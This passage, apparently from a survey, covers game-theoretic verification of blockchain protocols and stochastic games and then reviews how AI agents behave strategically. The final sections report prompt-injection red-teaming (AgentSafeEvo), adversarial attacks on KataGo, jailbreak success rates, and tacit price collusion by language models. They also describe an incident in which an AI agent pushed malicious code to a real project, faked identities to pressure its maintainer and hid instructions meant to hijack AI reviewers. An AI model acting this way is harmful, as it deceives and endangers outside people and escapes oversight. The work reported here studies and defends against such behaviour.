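*CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) automates these tests. The user supplies the game tree, the intended path and the payoffs at each leaf, where the game ends. Payoffs can be expressions such as a − f, so one check covers every possible balance and fee. Minor benefits, such as not having to wait, are treated as infinitesimals, which matter only when the sums of money are equal.

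CheckMate translates the problem for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. For weak immunity, it works as follows:

1. Create a true-or-false variable for every action at every node, and require exactly one true variable per node. Each solution is then a strategy profile.
2. Set the actions on the intended path to true.
3. For every agent and every leaf, require that if the agent's own actions on the way to that leaf are all true, its payoff there is at least 0. The other agents' actions do not appear in this condition, so they can do anything.
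4. Look for a solution that works for all permitted values of the symbols. If there is none, use the conflicting conditions to find a comparison that matters, such as whether b ≥ 0, and check the two cases separately.

Splitting into cases is necessary because the right defence may depend on the payoff values. For example, an agent choosing between payoffs of b and −b can always avoid a loss, but no single choice avoids one for every b.

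If the path has the property, CheckMate can return a strategy profile for each case as proof. If not, it can return a counterexample, such as a harmed agent and the moves that harm it. In that case it can also return the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the symbols that would make the property true. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a path is weakly immune exactly when a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 0.

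### Closing a Lightning channel

Brugger and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified closing game between users A and B, whose latest balances are a and b. Closing is worth α to each of them, and waiting for the money costs ε, where α and ε are infinitesimals. A revocation costs a fee f, and A would receive d more under an old split.

| A's move | B's response | A's payoff | B's payoff |
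|---|---|---|---|
| Close alone, latest split | None | α − ε | α |
| Propose a fair joint closing | Sign | α | α |
| Propose a fair joint closing | Ignore | −a | −b |
| Close alone, old split | Ignore | d + α − ε | −d + α |
| Close alone, old split | Revoke | −a | a − f + α |

The joint closing fails weak immunity because B can ignore the proposal, which leaves the deposit locked and gives A a payoff of −a. A has to make the proposal to follow the intended path, so the solver must satisfy −a ≥ 0, which is impossible when a is positive.

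The joint closing does have the other two properties if a + d ≥ f. B would rather sign than leave its own money locked. Revoking an old split costs B no more than accepting it, so A cannot expect to profit from cheating.

Closing alone with the latest split is weakly immune if α ≥ ε and a ≥ f. The second condition protects B, who receives A's balance but pays the fee if A cheats. But this path is not practical, because B would sign a fair proposal and A would then avoid the wait. So neither path in the simplified game is secure.

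The joint closing fails only because the simplified game does not let A close alone after B ignores the proposal, which Lightning allows. The full game of Rain and colleagues includes this move, unfair proposals, and changes to the split during closing. It has 221 nodes and about 16 trillion strategy profiles. In this game, both paths are weakly immune if each balance is at least f. Under some further conditions on changes to the split, the joint closing is also collusion resilient and practical, so it is secure.

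The condition on balances matters in practice. In a numerical example, the fee is 2 and each user starts with 5. Ignoring infinitesimals, the table shows what B gains or loses when A posts an old split.

| Latest split (A, B) | Old split that A posts | B ignores it | B revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) | (5, 5) | −2 | +1 |
| (1.8, 8.2) | (3, 7) | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| (1, 9) | (1.8, 8.2) | −0.8 | −1 |

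In the first row, B profits from A's attempt to cheat. In the second row, B loses money whether or not it revokes, so weak immunity fails. B still prefers to revoke, and A then loses its whole balance, so only a malicious A would try to cheat. In the third row, revoking costs B more than the theft does, so a rational B lets A keep the extra 0.8. Rain and colleagues conclude that users should never let a partner's balance fall below the fee.

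### How colluding intermediaries take a fee

Users without a shared channel can pay each other through intermediaries. Suppose A wants to send an amount m to B through P₁, P₂ and P₃, each of whom charges a fee f. The payment takes three steps:

1. B chooses a secret x and sends A its hash, a value that anyone can use to check x but not to work it out.
2. A locks m + 3f in a contract that pays P₁ if P₁ presents x before a deadline. P₁ locks m + 2f for P₂ in the same way, P₂ locks m + f for P₃, and P₃ locks m for B.
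3. B reveals x to P₃ to claim m. P₃ then uses x to claim m + f from P₂, and so on back to A. Each intermediary earns f.

In the Wormhole attack, P₃ learns x from B but sends it directly to P₁ instead of using it to claim money from P₂. P₁ then collects m + 3f from A. The contracts on either side of P₂ expire, so P₂ has locked up money without earning a fee. P₃ has paid out m, so P₁ and P₃ have 3f to share instead of the 2f they would have earned honestly.

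Without a side payment, P₃ would lose m, so the attack does not violate k-resilience. It does violate collusion resilience, because P₁ can reimburse P₃ and both can still profit. Rain and colleagues point out that cryptographic security proofs can miss such attacks. These proofs cover all behavior a protocol permits, which in Lightning includes each step of the Wormhole attack, but not whether that behavior is profitable.

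The routing protocol also fails weak immunity. If P₁ does nothing after A has locked its money, A has to wait for the contract to expire. This is called griefing. In the model, A loses only the infinitesimal ε from this delay, so routing passes a relaxed test called weaker immunity, which ignores infinitesimal losses. That test seems too lenient here, since griefing can lock up large sums for a long time.

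In a five-player model of the phase in which agents claim their money, the weakest precondition for security is "false", so no choice of fees or amounts can make this phase secure, and the protocol itself has to change. Fulgor, another routing protocol, uses a different secret for each contract, so P₃ cannot send P₁ a secret that would let P₁ claim A's money. This prevents the Wormhole attack but not griefing.

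### Checking larger games in parts

CheckMate's first version took 479 seconds to check the five-player model, which has 36,113 nodes. A rewritten version from 2024 took 11 seconds. Both versions encoded the entire game as one large formula for the solver. Bocevska and colleagues instead divide the game into subgames and combine the results.

A plain yes or no for each subgame isn't enough. In the market game, the part after entry is not weakly immune, because a price war would harm the newcomer. But a newcomer that stays out never gets there, so the whole game is weakly immune. CheckMate 2.0 therefore records which agents each subgame protects. To find out whether agent i is safe, it works back from the leaves:

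- A leaf is safe for agent i if its payoff there is at least 0.
- If another agent moves, every next node must be safe.
- If agent i moves on the intended path, the next node on that path must be safe.
- If agent i moves anywhere else, at least one next node must be safe.

The program checks collusion resilience by recording which coalitions each subgame withstands, and practicality by recording the payoffs that rational play in the subgame can produce. Bocevska and colleagues prove that the combined verdict is always correct.

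The table compares running times in seconds on the same server, with an eight-hour limit. The researchers deliberately used an inefficient model of tic-tac-toe as a stress test.

| Game | Nodes | Property | 2024 version | CheckMate 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint closing | 221 | Practicality | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Routing, three players | 21,688 | Collusion resilience | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Routing, three players | 21,688 | Practicality | 35 | 33 |
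| Tic-tac-toe | 549,946 | Collusion resilience | 287 | 5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 549,946 | Practicality | Over limit | 37 |

The new method is not always faster. For the joint closing, it split the problem into poorly chosen cases and called the solver 38,220 times, while the older version called it once.

The main advantage of analysing subgames separately is that the whole game never has to be stored at once. The four-player routing game has 144,342,306 nodes, too many for the 200 GB of disk space available. The researchers generated and analysed 1,440 subgames one at a time, keeping only the results. The remaining tree had 1,836 nodes. The protocol satisfied weaker immunity but not weak immunity, collusion resilience or practicality.

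### Errors and events outside the game

CheckMate's verdicts apply to a game that someone has written, not to the Lightning software. *Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) uses a script to generate the game tree from a description of the players, their actions and the order of moves. The script produced a closing game with 2,131 nodes, compared with 221 in the hand-built model. The hand-built model had left out several sequences of moves, such as B answering A's proposal with its own. Both models received the same security verdict, but the simplified closing game shows that a missing move can change the result. Writing the description still takes expert knowledge, and generating games directly from source code remains future work.

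The trees also assume that every agent sees all earlier moves. In reality, P₃ can send the secret to P₁ privately, so an honest user's defence might depend on something the user cannot observe.

The closing game also does not model network failures. A user who is offline during the waiting period cannot revoke an old split, but the game treats this as a decision to ignore the fraud. A proof that honest users never lose money therefore does not cover a lost connection. The game assumes that miners, who add transactions to the blockchain, always process a revocation successfully. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) proposes modelling the application, the blockchain and possibly the network as separate games with defined interfaces. It leaves open whether the application can be analysed completely separately from the blockchain.

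Weak immunity holds whatever the other agents want, as long as they use only the moves in the game tree. Collusion resilience and practicality can fail when agents have payoffs from outside the game, for example if a competitor pays P₁ to block payments. Collusion resilience also does not cover a coalition of all the agents, who might harm the wider system, for instance by creating coins out of nothing.

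Market prices are harder to include because they change without any agent choosing them. Rain and colleagues propose conditional actions, which are available only if an outside condition is true, such as a fall in the value of collateral. Treating the market as another player would not work, because under the definitions it would then have interests and could collude. They used conditional actions to model fAsset, a protocol that lets users trade tokens representing currencies from other blockchains. The model has six players and about 1.8 million nodes, and they were still analyzing its security when they published the paper.

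## Guarantees when outcomes depend on chance

Market prices, network failures and icy roads affect a system without being any agent's choice. A modeller can let an adversary control them, as Brice did with the rain that fills a dam, but this treats a one-in-a-billion failure the same as a common one. If the probabilities are known, the modeller can include them by using a concurrent stochastic game, which is a concurrent game structure whose transition function δ returns a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state. Strategies can also be random, assigning a probability to each action after every history.

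### Surely, almost surely and with probability at least p

A strategy profile now determines a probability distribution over runs, so "coalition A can guarantee ψ" has three possible meanings:

| Standard | What A's strategy must ensure, whatever the others do |
|---|---|
| Surely | Every possible run satisfies ψ |
| Almost surely | ψ has probability 1 |
| With probability at least p | ψ has probability p or more |

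Suppose a car tries to merge onto a motorway, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. The car almost surely merges eventually, because the probability of failing forever is 0. But it does not surely merge, because a run in which every attempt fails is still possible.

Ordinary ATL can express the first standard. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) point out that its formulas can be interpreted on a stochastic model by ignoring the probabilities and considering only which transitions are possible. For the third standard, they use a probabilistic version of ATL to check whether the flight control system of Perun, a rocket that carries experiments to the edge of space, can keep it on a safe trajectory with probability at least p despite the weather.

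For safety properties, the first two standards coincide. If a strategy allows a run that violates a safety property, the violation happens after finitely many steps. Each of those steps has positive probability if the other agents choose the matching actions, so the violation does too. Randomizing does not help a coalition meet this standard, because every action it might pick must be safe, so it could pick any one of them with certainty. The backward search for ATL therefore finds every state from which a coalition can keep the system safe with probability 1. Exact probabilities matter for safety only when the coalition cannot avoid all risk.

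### Two vehicles and two lanes

In one example, two vehicles meet repeatedly on a two-lane road. Each time, they choose lanes simultaneously and collide if they choose the same one. Vehicle 1 tries to avoid a collision, and vehicle 2 tries to cause one.

No deterministic strategy protects vehicle 1, since vehicle 2 may choose the same lane at the first encounter. If vehicle 1 tosses a fair coin, it avoids a collision with probability 1/2, whatever vehicle 2 does. A biased coin is worse, because vehicle 2 can choose the more likely lane. The highest probability of avoiding any collision that vehicle 1 can guarantee is therefore 1/2 for one encounter, (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024 for ten, and 0 for an unlimited number.

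The coin toss protects vehicle 1 even if vehicle 2 knows its program, but the guarantee drops to 0 if vehicle 2 can predict the output of the random number generator that vehicle 1 uses for the toss.

Let rₖ be the risk of a collision at encounter k, given that none has happened before. The probability of never colliding is the product of (1 − rₖ) over all encounters. If every rₖ is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum of the risks is finite. A constant risk of one in a million leaves a 37 percent chance of avoiding a collision over a million encounters, and about 0.005 percent over ten million. If the risk falls too slowly, the probability of never colliding is still zero. For example, with rₖ = 1/(k + 1), the probability of avoiding a collision over n encounters is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. With rₖ = 1/(k + 1)², which falls faster, the probability of never colliding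 is 1/2.

If the model is finite and all agents use memoryless strategies, the risk in each state never changes. The system then has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if it can reach a group of zero-risk states that it never leaves, such as a stretch of road with a barrier between the lanes. Otherwise, a useful guarantee needs a time limit. For example, a 0.99 probability of no collision in 10,000 encounters requires a constant risk per encounter of at most about one in a million.

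### Asking questions in rPATL

PRISM-games is a model checker for stochastic games. Its query language, rPATL, stands for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extended both to cover simultaneous choices and equilibria. One of their sample queries concerns two robots on a grid:

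⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U^≤10 goal₁]

It asks for the highest probability with which robot 1 can guarantee to reach its goal within ten steps without crashing, whatever robot 2 does. Another query gives each robot its own objective:

⟨⟨rbt₁ : rbt₂⟩⟩max≥2 (P[F goal₁] + P[¬crash U^≤10 goal₂])

This formula concerns welfare-optimal equilibria, which are the subgame-perfect equilibria with the highest sum of the two probabilities. It is true if that sum is at least 2. Each probability is at most 1, so both robots must then succeed with probability 1.

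With a lower threshold, the sum may not show whether the robots' results are equal. A total of 1.5 might mean 0.75 for each robot, or 1 for one and 0.5 for the other.

For safety, a bigger problem is that the query covers only the best equilibria. Suppose both vehicles in the lane example want to avoid a collision at a single encounter. They are in equilibrium if they choose different lanes, but also if each picks a lane by tossing a fair coin, because neither can improve its chances by changing its strategy alone. The query returns a probability of 1 that both stay safe, although the coin-toss equilibrium leads to a collision half the time. Like E-Nash, the query suits a designer who can recommend strategies to the agents.

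### How PRISM-games computes the answers

For a worst-case query, PRISM-games first merges the agents into two players, the coalition and everyone else. To find the probability of avoiding a crash for k steps, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Set V₀(s) = 1 in every safe state s and 0 in every crashed state.
2. For each safe state s, build a table with a row for each action aᵢ of the coalition and a column for each action bⱼ of the opponents. The entry zᵢⱼ is the expected value of Vₙ₋₁ in the next state if they play aᵢ and bⱼ.
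3. Find the probabilities xᵢ that maximise v, subject to Σᵢ xᵢ zᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j. This is a small linear program, and its solution v is Vₙ(s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until n = k.

The coalition can also use the probabilities xᵢ to randomise its actions. In the lane example, the table contains 0 where the lanes match and Vₙ₋₁ where they differ. The linear program gives x = (1/2, 1/2) and Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁/2, so V₁₀ = 1/1024.

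This method, called value iteration, gives exact answers for a fixed number of steps. For an unlimited horizon, the tool stops when the values hardly change between rounds, but this does not guarantee that they are close to the true values. The computed probability of ever crashing rises towards the true value from below, so stopping too early makes a system look safer than it is. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention methods that avoid this problem for simpler models by computing both a lower and an upper bound, and suggest extending them to concurrent games.

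For an equilibrium query, every state has two tables, one for each player's objective. The tool uses an SMT solver to find all the equilibria of these tables and keeps one with the highest total value for the two players. If each player has 16 actions, the solver may have to consider over 4.2 billion ways to choose which actions the two players use with positive probability. One benchmark table with 12 actions per player had 523,251 equilibria, and solving it took almost 1 hour and 50 minutes.

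Unlimited equilibrium queries also require that each objective is eventually settled with probability 1, whatever the agents do. Without this condition, the values can oscillate forever. Once one player's objective is settled, the tool assumes that this player helps the other. This is a convenient choice among equilibria because the first player is now indifferent to what happens, but that player could just as rationally obstruct the other.

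Kwiatkowska and colleagues checked models with over three million states in less than two hours. The largest of these gave the players real choices in only a few states. When the players had choices almost everywhere, the limit was hundreds of thousands of states for worst-case queries and tens of thousands for equilibrium queries.

### Robots crossing a grid

In one case study, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each tries to reach the other's starting corner. A robot can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally towards its goal. With probability 0.25, obstacles push it off course and it moves in a direction next to the intended one.

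The table shows the probability with which robot 1 eventually reaches its goal without a crash.

| Grid | Robot 2 is an adversary | Welfare-optimal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

Larger grids give robot 1 more room to avoid an adversary. The worst-case figures are still somewhat optimistic, because even a hostile robot 2 can only try to move towards its own goal and cannot turn round to chase robot 1.

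The equilibrium figures depend on the robots having unlimited time. If they have just enough steps to cross the grid, both have to take the diagonal, and on grids with an odd number of rows they have a high chance of crashing in the middle. With slightly more time, in the best equilibrium one robot takes the diagonal and the other takes a longer route.

Another case study shows why it matters to model simultaneous choices. In it, several service providers share information about whether a user pays, and refuse users they do not trust. In an earlier, turn-based model, the user dealt with one provider at a time. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues allowed simultaneous requests, the user could obtain more services without paying, because the providers had no time to warn each other.

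### Checking equilibria when agents care about probabilities

PRISM-games finds one good equilibrium, whereas rational verification can check all of them. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for concurrent stochastic games with LTL properties in the qualitative setting, which considers whether something holds almost surely, not its exact probability. Checking such properties is 2EXPTIME-complete, both for Nash equilibria and for the core. For Nash equilibria, this is the same complexity class as without chance, as long as agents care only about what holds almost surely.

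When agents maximise expected payoffs, a verifier might want to know whether some equilibrium gives agent 1 more than a 1 percent chance of crashing. If agent 1's payoff is 1 on safe runs and 0 on the others, the question is whether some equilibrium gives it an expected payoff below 0.99. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium with expected payoffs in given ranges, even if the agents take turns and receive payoffs only when the game ends. *Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) cites a proof for games with ten or more players.

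They also argue that expected payoffs describe many agents badly. Consider a choice between a certain $1 and a lottery ticket that pays $40 with probability 1/40. Both have an expected value of $1, but someone who urgently needs a dollar will take the dollar, and someone who can only be helped by $40 will take the ticket. A standard way to represent such attitudes is the entropic risk measure, which assigns a random payoff X the value

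M_ρ[X] = −(1/ρ) ln E[e^(−ρX)].

A positive ρ gives more weight to bad outcomes and a negative ρ to good ones. As ρ approaches 0, the measure approaches the expected value. Under this measure, the lottery ticket is worth about $0.03 at ρ = 1 and about $36 at ρ = −1, while the certain dollar is worth $1 in both cases.

In a risk-sensitive equilibrium, no agent can improve its own risk measure by deviating. Such equilibria always exist under the entropic measure if payoffs are non-negative, but finding one with values in given ranges is still undecidable. Brice and colleagues restore decidability by taking ρ to its two extremes:

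- An extreme pessimist values a strategy profile by the lowest payoff that has a positive probability.
- An extreme optimist values it by the highest payoff that has a positive probability.

The problem is then NP-complete, but it can be solved in polynomial time if all agents are optimists. Pessimists can represent safety-critical agents for which any chance of failure is unacceptable, while optimists can represent hackers, who are content with a small chance of success, especially if they can keep trying until an attack works. *Finding equilibria* covers agents who take turns. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) shows that the problem is also in NP when agents choose simultaneously, provided the game ends with probability 1.

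Extreme risk measures depend only on which outcomes are possible, so a verifier can use them without knowing exact probabilities, but they don't distinguish small risks from large ones. A pessimistic measure assigns the same value to a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision as to a certain collision, so brakes that reduced a vehicle's risk from certainty to one in a billion would not improve its result.

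### Probabilities known only within bounds

Designers usually estimate probabilities from data, and a guarantee of 0.99 means little if a small error in the estimates could reduce it to 0.9. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) therefore lets the modeller give an interval for each transition probability. An additional player, nature, picks the values within these intervals that are worst for the coalition.

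Suppose that when two vehicles choose the same lane, emergency braking prevents a collision with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. In the worst case, this probability is 0.8. Vehicle 1 still tosses a coin to choose its lane, and its probability of avoiding a collision in one encounter is 1/2 + 1/2 · 0.8 = 0.9. Over ten encounters, it can guarantee a probability of about 0.35 of avoiding any collision. If the true braking probability were 0.9, its probability of avoiding any collision would be about 0.60.

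In a worst-case query, nature and the opponents have the same objective, so the algorithm can treat them as one player. At each step of value iteration, it first finds nature's worst choice for every joint action and then solves the usual linear program. He and Parker prove that the result is the same whether nature chooses before or after the agents. They added the method to PRISM-games, where worst-case queries perform about as well as queries with exact probabilities.

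Equilibria are harder to make robust. A robust Nash equilibrium must be an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the intervals, and there may be none even if each choice has an equilibrium of its own. He and Parker look for robust equilibria in two-player games by assuming the probabilities that minimise the players' total payoff. This can produce false candidates, because a player may still gain by deviating under other probabilities. The algorithm therefore checks separately, for each player, whether any probabilities within the intervals would make a deviation profitable.

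The modeller still has to know which events are possible. They must either exclude each transition or give its probability a lower bound above zero, so they cannot assign an interval such as "between 0 and 0.001" to a fault that nobody has observed.

### Agents that perceive through neural networks

The models so far have finitely many states, but a vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, and many vehicles use neural networks to interpret their surroundings. Neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games can include both continuous states and neural networks. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) presents them as a model for systems such as self-driving cars and aircraft controllers.

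Each agent has finitely many local states and actions, and shares a continuous environment with the others. A neural network classifier maps the current state of the environment and all the agents to one of finitely many percepts, such as "vehicle ahead, close". The agent stores this percept in its local state. The network's weights are part of the model, so the analysis includes the situations that this particular network misclassifies.

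*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) develops algorithms for two neuro-symbolic agents with opposite objectives. The algorithms are for finding the highest payoff that one agent can guarantee against the other, and a strategy for achieving it. They extend value iteration and policy iteration to continuous environments.

The network in these games is used only for perception, while a conventional, symbolic mechanism makes the decisions. The highway network that crashed behind a braking car chose the driving actions itself, so it would not fit this model directly. The classifier's input is the mathematical state, such as positions and speeds, so a proof about the classifier does not cover errors caused by glare or a dirty camera unless the modeller adds them to the environment.

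Larger networks are also harder to analyze exactly. In a common type of network, each unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the network divides the continuous space into regions according to which units are active. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active units, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Not all combinations occur in practice, but this growth makes the approach much better suited to small classifiers with a few numerical inputs than to large networks that process images or text.

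## How AI agents behave towards strategic and hostile agents

Experiments up to December 2026 do not support assuming in general that AI co-players follow a fixed plan, that they are rational, or that only a few of them deviate. Agents that follow a fixed plan should keep to their instructions whatever others do, groups of rational agents should settle into equilibria, and if only a few agents deviate, it should be possible to estimate how many. In the experiments, some agents approach equilibrium play in simple repeated games, many cheat on tasks they were told to do honestly, and one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat.

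### Reasoning agents in repeated games

Language models often fail to play equilibria when given only the rules of a game, and small changes in wording can alter their choices. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that agents that reason in a particular way will still approach an equilibrium if they play the same opponents for long enough.

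The theorem concerns games with infinitely many rounds in which everyone sees all past actions and later payoffs count for less. Each agent reasons as follows:

1. It starts with a finite list of strategies that the others might be using, and a probability for each.
2. After every round, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule.
3. It draws one strategy from the list at random, according to the current probabilities.
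4. It plays a best response to that strategy.

Kang argues that this rule describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because models generate their output by random sampling. An agent that bets everything on one draw loses something compared with a true best response. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and p(g) is the current probability of strategy g, the loss is at most

D = 1 − Σ p(g)²,

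which is the probability that two independent draws differ. With two candidate strategies at 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02. The loss therefore disappears as the agent becomes sure of what it is facing.

The conclusion is that, for every ε > 0, there is almost surely a round after which play stays within ε of a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. This requires four assumptions:

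- Every agent uses the rule and carries out the plan it selects.
- Each agent's list includes the strategy that the others are really using.
- Observation eventually rules out every listed strategy that would give the agent different payoffs from the true one.
- The game is outside a class that includes rock-paper-scissors, where no equilibrium in deterministic actions exists.

The second assumption is demanding because the other agents' strategies depend on their own lists. John Nachbar showed in the 1990s that agents generally cannot both learn each other's strategies and respond optimally after every possible history. Kang avoids this problem by requiring accurate predictions only along the history that actually occurs.

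The simulations used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. Kang compared the unaided model, a version that predicts only the opponent's next move, and a version that follows the rule above. The simulations confirmed the theory's prediction that looking one move ahead is enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round, such as mutual defection, but that sustained cooperation requires planning further ahead. However, the model following the full rule only had to pick the opponent's strategy from a short list. A separate procedure then simulated the possible responses and chose the best one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a model would plan without such help.

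The theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes. This is a serious gap for systems like the shared machine, where one collision during learning does permanent damage. Reaching an equilibrium does not make the machine safe either, since every run of the three-agent version is an equilibrium run. And when an agent meets a stranger, nobody can check that the stranger's strategy is on the agent's list.

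### Auctions, marketplaces and prices

In some mechanisms, agents do not need to predict each other's behavior. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding its true value is optimal whatever the others do.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested whether language models bid their true value when they exchange messages over A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents. In 30 trials each, one model bid exactly its true value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3 percent of trials, though its bids were usually close. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial, because small errors in a bid rarely change who wins. With only 30 trials, the first model's record is compatible with a dishonesty rate of almost 10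 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

The same researchers had the models bargain. When offers and replies followed a fixed structure, every negotiation ended in agreement. In free conversation, about 97 percent did with one model and 93.3 percent with the other. The gap had seemed much larger until the researchers found that their software was misreading some of the conversations. In a third experiment, three agents had to divide goods fairly. They succeeded in 4.2 percent of trials, and the researchers reported the experiment as a failure.

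The paper reviews earlier studies in which models often accepted dominated offers, meaning offers worse than another option open to them. One possible cause is training on human feedback, which tends to reward agreeable answers. A co-player that knows models tend to accept such offers can exploit them.

In 2025, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where some AI agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. Every model they tested was strongly biased towards the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. A strategic seller would therefore reply instantly with a poor offer. An equilibrium check would miss this problem if it assumed rational buyers, who would wait and compare offers.

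Agents that respond well to each other's incentives can also harm people outside the game. Suppose two sellers each earn 2 per round if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the high price earns 3 once, after which both charge the competitive price forever. If a payoff one round later counts λ times as much, keeping the price high is worth 2/(1 − λ) and undercutting is worth 3 + λ/(1 − λ), so keeping the price high is at least as good whenever λ ≥ 1/2. Sellers this patient can therefore overcharge customers in equilibrium without communicating.

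In experiments cited by Kang, pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating (Calvano and colleagues, 2020), and language models produced similar results (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). The outcomes among language models depend on how their instructions are worded and whether they can communicate. Assad and colleagues (2024) linked the adoption of pricing algorithms to higher margins in real markets with few competitors. To protect customers, a verifier has to include a limit on prices in the property being checked, and A-Nash for that property may well fail.

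### Agents that train to find weaknesses

An agent's good play against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how it will cope with one trained specifically to beat it. In the best-known example, from 2022, a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. One adversary eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until too late.

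A 2024 follow-up study tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, many alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, usually with variations on the same trap.

Researchers have since applied alternating attack and defence to language-model agents that use tools. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender together, both based on the small model Qwen3-8B. The attacker writes an entire task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the information the tools return, and can hide malicious instructions in any of these. The defender then attempts the task several times.

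A larger model judges each attempt. The defender gets +1 for acting safely and −1 otherwise, plus another +1 or −1 depending on whether it did the legitimate part of the work. On a task with a legitimate part, a defender that refuses everything scores 0, while one that ignores the malicious instructions and finishes the job scores 2. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

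If the defender always fails a task in the same way, the attacker earns a high reward but the defender learns nothing, because training relies on comparing better attempts with worse ones. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores vary.

Before Qwen3-8B was trained together with an attacker model, attacks on it succeeded in 22 percent of cases on AgentDojo, a standard test of hidden instructions, and in 60 percent on MSB, which covers attacks through tools. Marking tool outputs as untrusted reduced the AgentDojo figure only to 19 percent. Training the two models together made Qwen3-8B more robust without reducing its general ability. The attacker also improved, and its attacks became more effective against much larger models not involved in the training.

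Tests against a trained attacker measure robustness only to the attacks that training found, so the defender's measured success rate can be far above its worst case. A better attacker may lower that rate, and failing to find one, however long the search, does not prove that the rate cannot fall further. A worst-case guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the defender stays safe, and it must hold for every possible attack. PRISM-games calculates the minimum over every strategy in its model, but only because the model is small and complete.

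AgentSafeEvo's search covers six categories of attack and uses an attacker with 8 billion parameters. It also depends on the judge, because the defender receives a reward when an attack causes harm that the judge fails to detect.

Real attackers can also try again. In a November 2026 competition listed in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. Against the most resistant model, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of at least one success after 231 attempts and a 95 percent chance after 1,000.

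### An attack on a real software project

AI agents can also act against others without any attacker provoking them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found this in July 2026 during routine tests of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do.

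The tests consisted of 122 attempts at two challenges. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison, AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the attacks succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

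In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into an open-source project. It opened an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, submitted the code, and invented other identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent hid instructions in its submission to hijack any AI assistant that might review it. The agent concluded in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have assumed that the developers were part of the test.

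AISI's conditions made such behaviour more likely. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* points out that tests like these usually set up a path for an attack, so they do not show how often a model would attack in ordinary use. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that it was acting against real people, and AISI's early analysis of this was mixed. In October, AISI followed up by investigating why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and what the case implies for overseeing such models.

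Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulated replication of an incident involving Mythos 5. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that concerned Anthropic. They took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real targets. In September, however, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

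Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer in order to complete its task, which did not require a hostile goal. Equilibrium checking can represent such an agent, but the modeller would have had to list "create an account and deceive a stranger" among the available actions. A model of the challenge alone would probably have left that action out.

### From cheating rates to a number of deviators

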